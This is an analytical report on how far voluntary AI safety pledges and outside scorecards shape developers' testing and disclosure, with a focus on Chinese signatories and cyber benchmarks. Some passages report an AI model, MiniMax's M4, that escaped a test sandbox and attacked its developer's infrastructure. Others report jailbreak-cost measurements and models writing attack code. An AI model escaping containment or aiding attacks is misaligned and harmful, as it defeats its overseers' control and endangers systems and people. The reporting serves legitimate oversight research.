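An AI pledge could work the same way only if some authority had the power to stop a model's release. Removing a company from the list of signatories would be a much milder penalty, and the Chinese Commitment doesn't include even that. Serious harm is also too rare to be the main ground for punishment, so a pledge would need penalties for skipping a test or hiding a result.

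**A common scale** let diners compare restaurants and researchers compare chemical plants. This is the hardest lesson to apply to AI, because there is no agreed measure of safety, and attacks that today's models struggle to resist may be useless for testing next year's. Leslie warned in a 2005 Stanford Graduate School of Business article that grades might not work for health insurers, because customers want different things and insurers might change their behaviour just to get the best grade. AI developers could likewise train a model to pass a known test. Scales for narrower questions seem more realistic, such as how many days outside testers had with a model before release.

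The hygiene cards put pressure on restaurants because customers saw the grade at the door while deciding where to eat, and a poor grade cost the restaurant money. Most of the public couldn't tell chemical companies apart, so a member company gained little by being cleaner than its rivals. Hospitals and banks that buy AI models could put similar pressure on developers, but they have no comparable grade to guide their choice.

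Even a pledge with all these features would be hard to evaluate by counting accidents. Ho and colleagues noted in a working paper that a few outbreaks cause most hospital admissions for food poisoning, so sound methods can miss even a large improvement. AI has far fewer companies to study. The estimates for chemical plants imply about 4.3 accidents per 100 plants each year without Responsible Care and 1.3 with it. If the Chinese Commitment's 22 signatories had accidents at these rates, they would have about one a year without the pledge and one every three or four years with it. Several years without an accident could therefore be due to an effective pledge or to luck, and the companies would have replaced their models many times before anyone could tell which.

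## Outside scorecards: how far companies keep their promises

Because there are so few accidents to count, outside groups mostly grade AI companies on what they publish. The grades resemble the hygiene grades posted in Los Angeles restaurants, but most of the graders never see what happens inside the companies.

### Scoring the White House commitments

In the most comprehensive study of whether companies kept a pledge, Wang and colleagues scored all sixteen signatories of the 2023 White House commitments, using evidence public by 31 December 2024.

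The commitments don't specify what a company must do to keep them, so the researchers first turned the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions, which they called indicators. The seventh commitment, for example, includes a general promise to empower trust and safety teams, advance safety research, advance privacy and protect children, and each of these became one indicator. A company earned the trust and safety point if its own documents identified such a team and showed that it had adequate resources or the authority to act on risks. Google and Inflection earned that point, while OpenAI earned only the other three under that commitment.

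The researchers scored sixteen companies on 30 indicators, a total of 480 judgements. They collected each company's blog posts, model cards and policies, and used an AI search tool to look for anything they had missed. They excluded leaks, press reports and outside analysis. Two researchers scored every indicator separately. They agreed on 363 of the 480 judgements, about 76%, and the whole team settled the rest. Much of the disagreement came from the vague wording of the commitments, which suggests that companies could also reasonably disagree about what they had promised.

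A company's overall score is the percentage of the 30 points that it earned. OpenAI earned 25, or 83%. Every point counts equally, so commitments with more indicators have more effect on the score. Public reporting has seven indicators and rewards for outsiders who find faults have two, so a company can raise its score more by describing its models fully than by paying people who find faults in them.

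OpenAI had the highest score, followed by Anthropic with 80% and Google with 77%. Apple, which signed a year after the first group, had the lowest at 13%. The average was 52%, according to the published abstract by Wang and colleagues. Companies did worst on securing model weights, where the average was 17% and eleven companies scored zero. The paper's detailed tables show averages of 53% and 23% instead, mostly because Palantir has full marks for weight security in the tables but none in the text.

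The companies' highest average score was 92%, for watermarking and other ways of showing that AI produced an image or recording. That average is inflated because half the companies made no image or audio models but still received the points.

The seven companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69%, against 45% for the eight that signed that September. But six of the first seven belonged to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association of leading developers, and averaged 74%. The seventh, Inflection, scored 37%, below the later group's average. Being a large frontier developer therefore seems to have mattered more than signing early.

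#### The missing "before" score

These figures don't show that the pledge changed anything, because the researchers scored companies only once and scored only signatories. Suppose the signatories would have averaged 45% just before they signed, and then reached 53%. If companies that never signed, such as xAI and Mistral, rose from 25% to 33% over the same period, both groups would have gained eight points, and there would be no sign that the pledge had helped. If the non-signatories had stayed at 25%, the pledge would look much more useful. Researchers could still roughly reconstruct the earlier scores from archived documents, and it would be worth doing.

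#### Is silence a broken promise?

A zero in this study means only that the researchers found no adequate public evidence, so a company that had good security but kept it secret would score zero on security.

Wang and colleagues accept this, but reply that it is fair to judge the companies on public evidence because they made their promises in public and have said they support transparency. They also point out that each indicator for weight security was met by at least one company. Anthropic, for instance, disclosed that it had a programme for detecting insider threats, and other companies could presumably disclose that much without helping anyone steal their model weights.

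This reply is strongest for the sixth commitment, the only one in which companies promised public reports, so a company that says nothing has broken its promise, at least if its model falls within the pledge's scope. Every company except Apple described inappropriate uses. But only Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI earned the point for publishing safety evaluations, and of those five, only Anthropic and OpenAI earned the point for publishing the adversarial testing that helped them decide whether a model was fit to release. So fourteen of the sixteen companies fell short on the part of the pledge that matters most for competition over safety.

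The reply is weaker for the other seven commitments. A promise to protect model weights doesn't require a company to tell the public how it protects them, so the 17% average is better evidence of secrecy than of bad security.

The scoring could also be too generous, because the researchers gave credit for good steps but subtracted nothing for contrary conduct. Meta got the point for protecting children because it worked with child protection groups, even though end-to-end encryption on its platforms prevents detection of child sexual exploitation.

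Still, the researchers judged the companies more strictly than the companies judged themselves. Salesforce credited itself with rewarding outsiders who find faults, but the researchers gave it no point because it did not specify that its reward programme covered AI systems.

### Who met the Seoul deadline

The Seoul Commitments are easier to check because the promised safety frameworks had a deadline. *Towards Frontier Safety Policies Plus* (2025) records that they were due by the Paris summit of 10 and 11 February 2025.

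Four companies had published safety frameworks by September 2024, according to *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* (2024). Anthropic and OpenAI published theirs in 2023. Google DeepMind published its framework in May 2024, the month of the Seoul summit, and the coding start-up Magic did so in July, months before it signed the Seoul commitments.

The evaluation organisation METR keeps a list of frameworks. In March 2025, a month after the deadline, METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* sorted the twenty companies that had signed by then as follows:

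- Published: Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google DeepMind, Magic, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, Nvidia and OpenAI.
- Published only as a draft: xAI, which finished its framework later in 2025.
- Published something narrower: IBM, which summarised its existing governance practices, and Samsung, whose framework covers AI that runs on its devices.
- Published nothing: 01.AI, Inflection, MiniMax, Mistral, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu.

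By December 2025, the last group on METR's list had not changed, and the total was still twelve. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) likewise found that eight of the twenty signatories had failed to honour the commitment, including all three Chinese companies. Zhipu and Mistral still had no framework in mid-2026. Some of these companies could argue that they had no frontier models for a framework to cover, but that would be harder for Zhipu to argue than for Samsung.

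This is probably the best evidence from any scorecard that a pledge changed what companies published. The number of frameworks tripled in the six months around the deadline, and the new ones were the kind the pledge required. European regulation may have contributed, since a draft code of practice for the EU's AI Act also called for safety frameworks. But the Act's obligations for developers of general-purpose models did not begin until August 2025, so the Paris deadline explains the timing better. None of the companies that missed the deadline had published a framework by the end of the year, so they seem to have faced no pressure to catch up.

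#### What the frameworks contain

Some companies have published frameworks that leave out parts of what they promised in Seoul. In *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), METR checked the twelve frameworks for nine elements. Nine frameworks set thresholds for dangerous capabilities, nine include conditions for halting a release, and eight include conditions for halting development. The Seoul text calls for all three, but only six frameworks have them all. Those six, from Anthropic, G42, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, are also the only ones with all nine elements.

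If publishing a framework led competitors to do better, later frameworks should match or exceed earlier ones. Frameworks from the four companies that had published by September 2024 include 8.5 of the nine elements on average, and those from the eight later companies include 6.9. G42, Meta and Microsoft matched the leaders, so some companies did imitate the stronger frameworks, but Cohere's has only four elements and Naver's and Nvidia's have five each. This test is crude because a framework gets the same credit for a loose threshold as for a precise one.

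In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) tried to measure quality as well, using 65 weighted criteria drawn from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. All twelve frameworks scored low. The researchers think this may be natural for such a young field, but they also found many commitments too vague for anyone, even a careful outside reviewer, to determine whether a company had kept them.

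Reviewers for the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) found that Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI had weakened or dropped earlier promises to pause on their own if a model became too dangerous. Anthropic now promises only to consider a pause, depending on what its competitors do, and OpenAI's framework lets it adjust its requirements in response to competitors. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) took the report as a sign that the voluntary system had begun to erode before governments had replaced it.

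Conditions of this kind can sometimes help. In the repeated game described earlier, two developers can keep each other careful by threatening to stop being careful if the other does. But the threat works only if each company also promises to be careful while its rivals are, and "consider" is a weak word for that promise. If every company may relax when another does, the least careful developer could set the standard for all of them.

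### Transparency over three editions

Two groups have scored companies repeatedly, which makes it possible to look for change. The older scorecard is the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which researchers at Stanford and other universities have published three times. Many of its 100 indicators cover subjects that safety pledges don't include, such as how much a developer pays people to label its data.

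Ten developers averaged 37 out of 100 for transparency in October 2023, according to *The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index*. The average rose to 58 in the index's second edition six months later, then fell to 40 in the third, in December 2025. Foxxe Labs' *Stanford AI Index 2026* (2026) calls this 31% drop a collapse.

Those averages are not directly comparable. For the first edition, the researchers searched for public information themselves. For the second, they asked developers to submit reports, which could include previously unpublished information, so part of the 21-point rise came from the change in method. For the third, they added indicators and made several existing ones stricter, as Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) explains. They also scored Alibaba, DeepSeek, Midjourney and xAI for the first time.

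The newcomers can't account for much of the fall unless they published almost nothing. Thirteen companies averaging 40 have 520 points in total, so even if the four newcomers had all scored zero, the other nine would average only 58, the same as in the previous edition. The harder indicators may explain much more of the fall, but it isn't clear how much, so the drop is weak evidence that companies became more secretive. The scores show no sign of companies steadily outdoing each other after the Seoul summit.

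A company can be very open about its training data and still not keep its safety promises. IBM came first in the third edition of the index, according to AICatNews' *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, but it scored 53% on the White House commitments and is one of the Seoul signatories that never published a safety framework for severe risks.

Scorecards like this may soon have less public information to draw on. Partnership on AI's *2026 Transparency Report on Foundation Model Impacts* (2026) warns that voluntary commitments and new laws increasingly have companies share information privately. The White House accord of September 2026 is one such commitment.

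### The AI Safety Index and its Chinese companies

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from new technologies, publishes the AI Safety Index about twice a year. For the July 2026 edition, its staff gathered evidence on 37 indicators from public documents and a company survey. Seven outside experts then graded nine companies in up to six areas each, such as risk assessment and governance. The experts decided for themselves how much to weigh each indicator. A company's overall score is the average of its six area scores, on a scale where 4.0 is an A, 2.0 a C, 1.0 a D and zero an F.

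The next table adds the scores from the two editions before it, *AI Safety Index Summer 2025* and *AI Safety Index Winter 2025*.

| Company | July 2025 | December 2025 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.64 (C+) | 2.67 (C+) | 2.66 (C+) |
| OpenAI | 2.10 (C) | 2.31 (C+) | 2.28 (C) |
| Google DeepMind | 1.76 (C-) | 2.08 (C) | 2.01 (C) |
| Meta | 1.06 (D) | 1.10 (D) | 1.32 (D+) |
| Zhipu (now Z.ai) | 0.62 (F) | 1.12 (D) | 0.88 (D-) |
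| Alibaba Cloud | not graded | 0.98 (D-) | 0.87 (D-) |
| xAI | 1.23 (D) | 1.17 (D) | 0.65 (F) |
| DeepSeek | 0.37 (F) | 1.02 (D) | 0.47 (F) |
| Mistral | not graded | not graded | 0.33 (F) |

The average score of the seven companies in all three editions rose from 1.40 to 1.64, then fell to 1.47. Between the last two editions, every company's score fell except Meta's. If companies were competing to be safer, and the experts could see it, scores would probably have risen more clearly.

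The index is too imprecise for small changes to mean much, though. Between the last two editions, the institute added indicators on safety incidents and military use, two reviewers left the panel, and one joined. DeepSeek's score nearly tripled and then more than halved within a year, but its safety practices probably didn't change that much.

Chinese law also affects the scores. In the December 2025 edition, reviewers commended Chinese companies for practices that domestic rules require, such as labelling AI content and reporting incidents. In July 2026 the institute concluded that the ratings of Alibaba, DeepSeek and Zhipu largely reflected Chinese regulations rather than the companies' own safety leadership.

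All three companies signed the Chinese Commitment. In July 2026, each got an F for risk assessment because reviewers found little or nothing to assess. None had published a safety framework. Alibaba and Zhipu did best on current harms, a category that includes results on standard safety tests, and each got a C-. Alibaba's test results were stronger than reviewers had expected.

These grades are an imperfect test of the pledges because the institute counts pledges as part of the grade, so a company can score slightly better just by signing. One indicator is whether a company signed in Seoul. Companies without a safety framework got credit in that area for having signed relevant commitments, which one reviewer dismissed as "generic and used only as a reference". Another indicator is whether a company has endorsed a call to prohibit the development of superintelligence, which is a political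 position more than a safety practice.

Even with that help, signing doesn't predict much about a company's score. Zhipu signed in both Seoul and Beijing, while Alibaba signed only the Chinese Commitment, yet their scores differ by just 0.01. Mistral signed in Seoul and came last. The institute didn't grade the non-signatories Moonshot and StepFun, which would have been the most useful comparison.

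The institute acknowledges that it can't verify companies' claims and has to assume their official reports are truthful. Direct tests can give quite different results. In July 2026 the research group FAR.AI measured how much it would cost an attacker to get four models to help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks (*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, 2026). Getting past the safeguards on Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro cost under $300, while those on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol held, although Google DeepMind and OpenAI had both got a C from the Future of Life Institute that month. *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* (Whitehead, 2026) reports that a newer tracker of how models behave as agents also found large differences, with open-weight models doing worst.

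### Has a score changed what a company does?

Companies have responded to the people who grade them. In December 2025 the institute credited Anthropic and Google DeepMind for completing its survey and advised Meta to complete it too, which Meta had done by the next edition. But xAI, which had always answered before, did not answer in 2026. Developers have also become less willing to help with the Transparency Index. In 2024 they submitted reports on themselves, but only seven of thirteen did so for the 2025 edition, according to Stanford CRFM's *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers* (2025). The researchers had to prepare the other six, including Anthropic's.

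The most convincing example of a wider change is Anthropic's whistleblowing policy, which sets out how employees can report safety concerns. The Future of Life Institute's index grades companies on whether they publish such a policy. Anthropic shared details of its policy for the December 2025 edition and promised to publish it, which it had done by July 2026. The index may well have prompted the release, or at least sped it up. But Anthropic was also adapting to new AI safety laws in California and Europe in that period, and no one has publicly attributed the release to the index score.

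Filling in a survey and publishing an existing policy take little effort. The Future of Life Institute also grades companies on whether they run controlled trials to measure how much a model helps people cause harm. Running these trials takes much more work. In December 2025 the institute criticised Anthropic for not running one in its latest round of risk assessment. Seven months later, the institute found that none of the nine companies had run one for the flagship model it graded.

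## What Chinese developers have disclosed since signing

The Future of Life Institute marked Chinese developers down for having no safety frameworks, although the Chinese Commitment doesn't require them. The Commitment requires signatories to disclose how they govern safety and what their models can and can't do. The signatories have given one joint account of how they carry out these promises.

### The signatories' own account

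CAICT and the AIIA launched a disclosure website for the Commitment in July 2025. Concordia AI reported that the site lists the 22 signatories and briefly summarises 43 common practices for carrying out the six commitments. CAICT had been collecting these practices since March. According to CAICT's January 2026 report, 18 companies disclosed what they were doing. Four signatories therefore seem to have contributed nothing, perhaps because some of the five newcomers had joined too late.

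Concordia AI found the disclosures too generic to give much insight into any one company. Suppose an entry read "companies use expert red teams to test models before release". This could describe forty people spending two months on each model or two engineers spending an afternoon on it, and could be true of all 18 companies or only three. Because the entry wouldn't name any company, a customer couldn't use it to tell whether Baidu or Tencent was more careful, and neither company would have much reason to improve on what it described.

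CAICT had asked the signatories for more detail than this, so it presumably knows more about individual companies than the public does. It may have had to pool the answers to get them. According to the official account of the launch, carried by the Chinese security site Secrss, foreign experts at the conference highly praised China's work on the pledge.

CAICT's report names a few companies. China Mobile issued internal guidelines on the risks of AI infrastructure, services and applications. Tencent and Alibaba set up bodies to govern AI safety, and Alibaba has compliance requirements for personal information, content, model safety and intellectual property throughout a product's life. This is some evidence that companies are keeping Commitment I, which promises specialist teams. But the report is more specific about OpenAI, describing a four-level risk scale and a rule about the levels at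 which OpenAI may release models, while for Alibaba it only lists the topics its requirements cover.

CAICT itself seems unsatisfied with how much companies share. In a report six months after the website opened, it complained that data on vulnerabilities, lessons from past cases and methods of defence were still scattered among companies, with no platform for sharing them. Signatories will find it hard to compete on safety if they can't easily learn from each other's safety work.

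More detailed disclosure is possible in China. Around the time of the conference where CAICT promoted the pledge, the state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI released a framework for managing severe risks. A long accompanying technical report describes tests of 18 leading models for warning signs in areas such as cyberattacks, biological and chemical risks, deception and self-replication. The laboratory has not signed the Commitment, and it presumably has less to lose from a bad result than a company selling a chatbot.

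CAICT promised further disclosure after the July 2025 round, but its January 2026 report mentions only that round, and CAICT does not seem to have published another since.

### SemiAnalysis's count of 857 releases

In October 2026 SemiAnalysis, a technology research firm in California, published a count of Chinese developers' safety disclosures in *Beijing Will Not Pace the Frontier*. It covered 857 models that nine developers released between 2021 and 15 September 2026. Seven of the nine had signed the Chinese Commitment: Alibaba, Baidu, ByteDance, DeepSeek, MiniMax, Tencent and Zhipu. Moonshot and StepFun had not.

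SemiAnalysis counted a release as having a safety result only if it could match a published finding to that version of the model. The finding could concern harmful answers, ways around the model's safeguards, privacy, refusals or dangerous capabilities, according to SecurityLab's *Дешевле, злее и без соплей* (2026), a Russian news report on the count. SemiAnalysis did not count a company's general statement that it red-teams its models.

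SemiAnalysis sorted the releases as follows:

- 31 (3.6%) had a published safety result.
- 10 came with claims about safety testing but no figures.
- 3 had tests that appeared only in press or investor accounts.
- 813 (94.9%) had nothing.

Only nine releases, or 1.1% of the total, had a result available by launch. SecurityLab reports that results for another 16 came out afterwards, with a median delay of 42 days and a maximum of 349. It gives no timing for the other six.

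A delay of 42 days is long for an AI model. Customers may already have built products on it, and if the weights are open, anyone who wanted a copy has one. A result published that late can still help people decide whether to keep using the model, but it can't influence the company's decision to release it. After 349 days, the company has probably moved on to a newer model.

The nine results available at launch were also fairly limited. Only four covered how safely the model behaved, and only three documents included tests for cyberattack or biological capabilities. Zhipu's disclosure for GLM-5.3 came closest to a real assessment of these dangers.

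#### Large companies and start-ups

| Developers | Signed the Chinese Commitment | Releases | With a published result | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba, Baidu, ByteDance, Tencent | All four | 540 | 11 | 2.0% |
| DeepSeek, MiniMax, Moonshot, StepFun, Zhipu | Three of five | 317 | 20 | 6.3% |
| All nine | Seven of nine | 857 | 31 | 3.6% |

The start-ups published results for about three times as large a share of their releases as the large companies did. This casts some doubt on whether the pledge increases disclosure, because all four large companies signed it.

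But the shares exaggerate the difference. SemiAnalysis counted variants separately, so a company that releases one model in eight sizes and publishes test results only for the largest is counted as publishing results for one release in eight. The large companies averaged 135 releases each, which can't all have been flagship models. They published results for just under three releases each, and the start-ups for four. The large companies' share may be lower only because they release more minor variants and don't publish results for them.

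### How much the count says about the pledge

The headline figure of 3.6% is a poor measure of the pledge's effect. The period SemiAnalysis studied began almost four years before companies signed, so the figure includes releases made before the pledge existed. The Commitment also doesn't require companies to publish test results, so the lack of results for 813 releases doesn't show that companies broke it.

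The count also leaves out any tests the companies ran privately, a possibility noted in China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026). SemiAnalysis counted only Chinese developers, so its figure can't be used to tell whether American developers do better. Those developers also release small variants, and Wang and colleagues credited only five of the sixteen White House signatories with publishing safety evaluations.

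Still, the count puts a rough limit on what the pledge could have achieved. Even if only 300 of the 857 releases came after the signing, and all 31 results belonged to those 300, companies would have published results for only about 10% of their releases since signing. The pledge may have encouraged some disclosure, but it did not make publishing test results normal practice.

#### Comparing before and after

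A proper test of the pledge would compare disclosure rates from before and after the signing, both for signatories and for Moonshot and StepFun. Wang and colleagues' scores did not include these rates.

The published totals don't allow this comparison. They combine Moonshot and StepFun with three start-ups that signed, so the two non-signatories could account for all 20 of the start-ups' results or for none. The totals also aren't split at the date of signing. SemiAnalysis could probably make the comparison quite easily, since it would need only the developer, date and result for each release.

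Reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before answering, can roughly stand in for releases since the signing, because they began to appear in China only around that time and almost all came after it. SecurityLab reports that 93% of these releases had no published test results, so about 7% did, roughly twice the rate for all releases. If the 93% excludes releases with vague claims or second-hand reports, the comparable rate for all releases is 5%.

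This suggests that disclosure has become somewhat more common since the signing. It doesn't show that the pledge caused the increase, because reasoning models tend to be a company's most important products, which it is more likely to document. They are also more capable than the models of 2022, so companies have more risks to report. The figure also includes Moonshot and StepFun, which did not sign the pledge.

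Even the full comparison would depend on very few results. Suppose Moonshot and StepFun had made 80 releases between them since December 2024 and had published results for five, or about 6%. A single safety report covering three sizes of the same model would raise their rate to 10%. Because one document could create or erase a difference of that size, the difference would not be strong evidence about a pledge.

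Even with more data, comparing signatories with non-signatories would also not show whether the pledge works through competition. If it does, non-signatories such as Moonshot and StepFun should respond to signatories' higher standards by raising their own. Both groups would then improve together, as they would if the pledge had no effect and something else had led them all to disclose more. Only the dates of particular disclosures could help tell these explanations apart.

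#### Disclosures since the count ended

Moonshot has since disclosed a test result about a dangerous ability without a pledge. The Next Web (October 2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, reported that the company had removed cyberattack material from the model's training, which lowered its score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%. The result was not especially flattering, since the previous model had scored only 33%. Publishing specific figures like these is closer to what developers would need to do to compete on safety than anything the Commitment requires.

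MiniMax, which did sign, followed in December with its M4 model. In *Chinese AI firms strengthen security measures, including delaying release of parameters*, a report for the state-run *Global Times*, Ma (2026) reports that in the company's tests, M4 broke published encryption schemes that nobody was known to have broken before. It also combined software flaws to escape from a sandbox, a closed environment for testing, and attack MiniMax's own infrastructure. MiniMax responded by strengthening its defences and withholding some abilities from the public version, which it would offer only to a limited number of Chinese research institutions.

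A company that admits its model attacked the company's own systems discloses much more than one that includes a sentence about possible misuse. But the findings also advertise M4's capabilities, and Ma gives no success rates or figures for how well the public version's safeguards work. A rival could try to build a model that breaks more encryption schemes, but it would have no safeguard figures to beat. The disclosure could therefore push companies to compete on capability, when a safety pledge is meant to make them compete on safety.

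Neither disclosure alone is much evidence that the pledge had an effect. Both came almost two years after the signing, and only one came from a signatory. DeepSeek also published a policy on severe risks in the same period. Chinese developers may be disclosing more because their models have become dangerous enough that silence is harder to defend.

### CAICT's tests, with the names removed

CAICT also tests models itself. It launched its AI safety benchmark with the AIIA in April 2024, eight months before companies signed the Commitment, so the programme did not result from the pledge. The first tests covered safeguards against deliberate attacks. An update in May 2025 reported only on hallucination, false statements that a model presents as fact. All fifteen models hallucinated more than 10% of the time, according to ChinAI, a newsletter that translates Chinese writing about AI.

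The more revealing tests came in July 2025, when CAICT assessed 15 open-source coding models from three signatories. Nine were Alibaba's Qwen models, four were Zhipu's GLM models and two were DeepSeek's, as ChinAI reported in a later issue. CAICT rated them as follows:

- controllable risk: 1 model
- low risk: 3 models
- medium risk: 9 models
- high risk: 2 models.

CAICT published the full results that November. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24* gives the main figures. People without expert knowledge got working attack code in 32.7% of attempts, and 9.5% of the outputs could do real harm without changes. When testers used more advanced attack methods, the models refused less than 40% of the time. They resisted 53.7% of requests to rewrite code for malicious purposes.

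Figures like these could make developers compete on safety, because they measure a specific danger and come from an outside body that ran the same tests on several companies' models. But CAICT withheld most of the names, so customers can't tell which two models were high-risk, and neither Zhipu nor DeepSeek has to explain why its model did worse than a competitor's.

Although the ratings are anonymous, at least five of Alibaba's nine models must have been medium- or high-risk, because only four of the 15 models tested got one of the two better ratings. The same reasoning doesn't narrow down the other two companies' results. Zhipu's four models could have taken all four of the better ratings, and DeepSeek's two could have been the two high-risk models or among the safest.

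CAICT may have had good reasons for leaving out names, but the argument for secrecy is fairly weak when models are open-source, as these were. Companies might refuse to cooperate if they expected public embarrassment, but CAICT could have downloaded and tested the models without their help. Attackers could do the same, even though a list of the weakest models would be useful to them. Because the models were already public when CAICT tested them, the results don't show whether the companies had found the same weaknesses before release.

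CAICT has named a model at least once. It worked with Ant Group to test the largest version of DeepSeek's R1, and found that 6% of the model's reasoning processes touched on sensitive categories of content. Ant Group and DeepSeek are both signatories, so one signatory helped test another's model and the result became public. But the test concerned content, and a single case doesn't show that signatories regularly check each other.

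#### The 2026 round

In 2026 CAICT invited companies to register for a new round of assessments. ChinAI reported that testing would take place in June and July, and that CAICT would then issue certificates and publicise the results. The programme includes the safety of coding models, platforms for developing large models, AI smartphones, and agents that automate security work.

Certificates would give companies something to show customers, which the anonymous results of 2025 did not. That could make careful testing more profitable if customers understand what a certificate covers. But registration is voluntary, and a company that expects a poor result can skip it. If CAICT names only the companies that pass, customers will have to notice which names are missing, and Jin, Luca and Martin's laboratory experiment suggests that many won't.

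A certificate may also encourage companies to reach the pass mark and stop there. A company whose model refuses 80% of malicious coding requests would have little reason to aim for 95% if both rates earn the same certificate. Publishing the scores would give companies more reason to keep improving.

In a separate project, Chinese authorities began building a safety benchmark in July 2026 to deal with problems such as data leaks and hallucinations, according to *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks* (Chen, 2026). A standard set of tests could make companies' results easier to compare, but only if someone publishes the results with the companies' names.

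### Tests the public never sees

Companies in China must complete a security assessment and file with the authorities before launching a generative AI service to the public. All the developers in SemiAnalysis's count that run public chatbots there have therefore presumably tested their models, even if they published nothing.

Chinese companies may reasonably see little need to publish their assessment results, because the regulator, which can stop a launch, has already seen them. American developers that don't have to submit similar assessments to a regulator have more need to persuade the public directly. Some of the gap between the two countries' published records may therefore reflect a difference in audience rather than in the amount of testing.

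But this defence is much stronger for some dangers than for others. According to Concordia AI's summary, CAICT itself says Chinese evaluations focus on compliance with domestic laws, policies and values, while foreign ones put more emphasis on frontier risks and malicious intentions. SecurityLab notes that developers of frontier models face no mandatory check for dangerous capabilities.

Even if a company has published nothing on either subject, outsiders can safely assume that it tested its model for politically sensitive answers, but not that it checked whether the model can help with a biological weapon. No filing requirement covers cyberattack or biological capabilities, so the few launch documents in SemiAnalysis's count that discussed them matter more.

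Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* found that Chinese frontier developers generally treat safety as a compliance obligation, not as a research priority of their own. A company with that attitude will tend to run only the tests it has to. Several people told Asia Society that American restrictions on computing power had left Chinese developers with less capacity for testing. This could explain why a company skips an evaluation that needs a lot of computing power, but not why it doesn't publish one it has already done.

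Official inspections give some idea of private compliance. China's cybersecurity police inspected registered AI models and services during 2026 and found problems with the sourcing, labelling or use of training data at more than 60% of the companies (Faisal, 2026). More than 200 services also failed to meet cybersecurity requirements. Signatories had promised to prevent similar failings in Commitments III and IV. But the police did not say how many companies they had inspected and, like CAICT, named none of them, so the results don't show whether signatories did better than other companies.

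## Whether published test results let developers check one another

Developers can compete on safety only if each can see its rivals' results and judge whether they are sound. Most Chinese disclosures don't allow this, because they name no company or give no numbers. American developers publish much more. In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI published long system cards two days apart, and both had tested their newest model's hacking ability on the same two public benchmarks. These two should therefore be the developers most able to check each other's published results.

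### The same test under different rules

ExploitBench tests whether a model can turn a known software flaw into a working attack. It uses 41 flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. A model can earn up to 16 points for each flaw. The first points are for reaching the faulty code, and the last are for a full exploit, which lets an attacker run any code.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports a score of 100%. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 reports 222 full exploits in 410 runs, or 54%. These figures measure different things, so they do not show that OpenAI's model is almost twice as good at hacking, though it may well be better.

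OpenAI gave Astra five attempts at each flaw and awarded full marks if any attempt produced a full exploit. Anthropic ran Mythos 5.1 ten times on each flaw and counted every run separately. In half of those runs, the testing software prompted the model to continue if it stopped early. The 222 successes could have come from as few as 23 flaws or from all 41, so if one success in ten runs were enough, Mythos 5.1 would have solved between 56% and 100% of the flaws.

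Both companies also use a measure called Cap Percent, but OpenAI calculates it from five attempts and Anthropic from three chosen at random. Anthropic warns that its results may not be directly comparable with those on public leaderboards.

ExploitGym is a larger benchmark with 869 flaws, of which Astra solved 42.4%, according to Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check*. The companies also set different limits on this test. OpenAI limited how much text the model could produce but not how long it could take, while Anthropic limited the time to two or six hours. A slow model that writes little would therefore do better under OpenAI's limits than under Anthropic's.

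The companies then reached different conclusions. OpenAI rated Astra "Critical", a level for models that can find and exploit unknown flaws in well-protected systems without human help. Anthropic put Mythos 5.1 in the lower of its two risk tiers, but said the model was getting closer to the upper tier, which covers fully autonomous attacks with new methods.

The verdicts may reflect a real difference between the models, but OpenAI also gave its model a lot of help and time. In one test, Astra could use up to 64 subagents. It took 29 hours to break into a browser that lacked some of its normal protections, then 12 more to adapt the attack to the official release. The verdicts don't show what Mythos 5.1 would have done with the same help and time.

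Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) also has sections on cybersecurity, outside testing and elicitation, the effort testers make to draw out a model's abilities. The nearest Chinese counterpart is probably Zhipu's disclosure for GLM-5.3. Moonshot published a hacking score of 81%, but a competitor would need to know the test conditions before trying to match it.

### What has to match

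Two results are comparable only if several conditions are the same, or if readers know enough to allow for the differences. The conditions for ExploitBench were as follows.

| Condition | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Model version | GPT-6 Astra | Claude Mythos 5.1, which only vetted users can access directly |
| Test | ExploitBench, 41 flaws | ExploitBench, 41 flaws |
| Effort to draw out the ability | Best of five attempts, on OpenAI's own infrastructure | Every run counted, up to 300 turns each, on the benchmark authors' software |
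| Safeguards | Not specified in the description of the test | Off |
| Who ran it | OpenAI | Anthropic |
| Publication | 3 September 2026 | 1 September 2026 |

The missing entry on safeguards probably matters little here, because Astra could hardly have scored 100% if safeguards had been blocking its exploits.

The model version matters more. Fable 5.1, the public version, has the same weights as Mythos 5.1, but when its safeguards detect a hacking request, an older and weaker model usually answers instead. Anthropic says Fable therefore performs nearly the same as that older model on cyber tasks. If OpenAI bought ordinary access to Fable and repeated the test, it would not get Anthropic's result. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes a similar split for the November versions.

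Open-weight models are much easier to check because competitors can repeat a test on them as often as they like. Many Chinese models are open-weight, so competitors can often test them more thoroughly than Anthropic's, even though Chinese developers publish few safety results.

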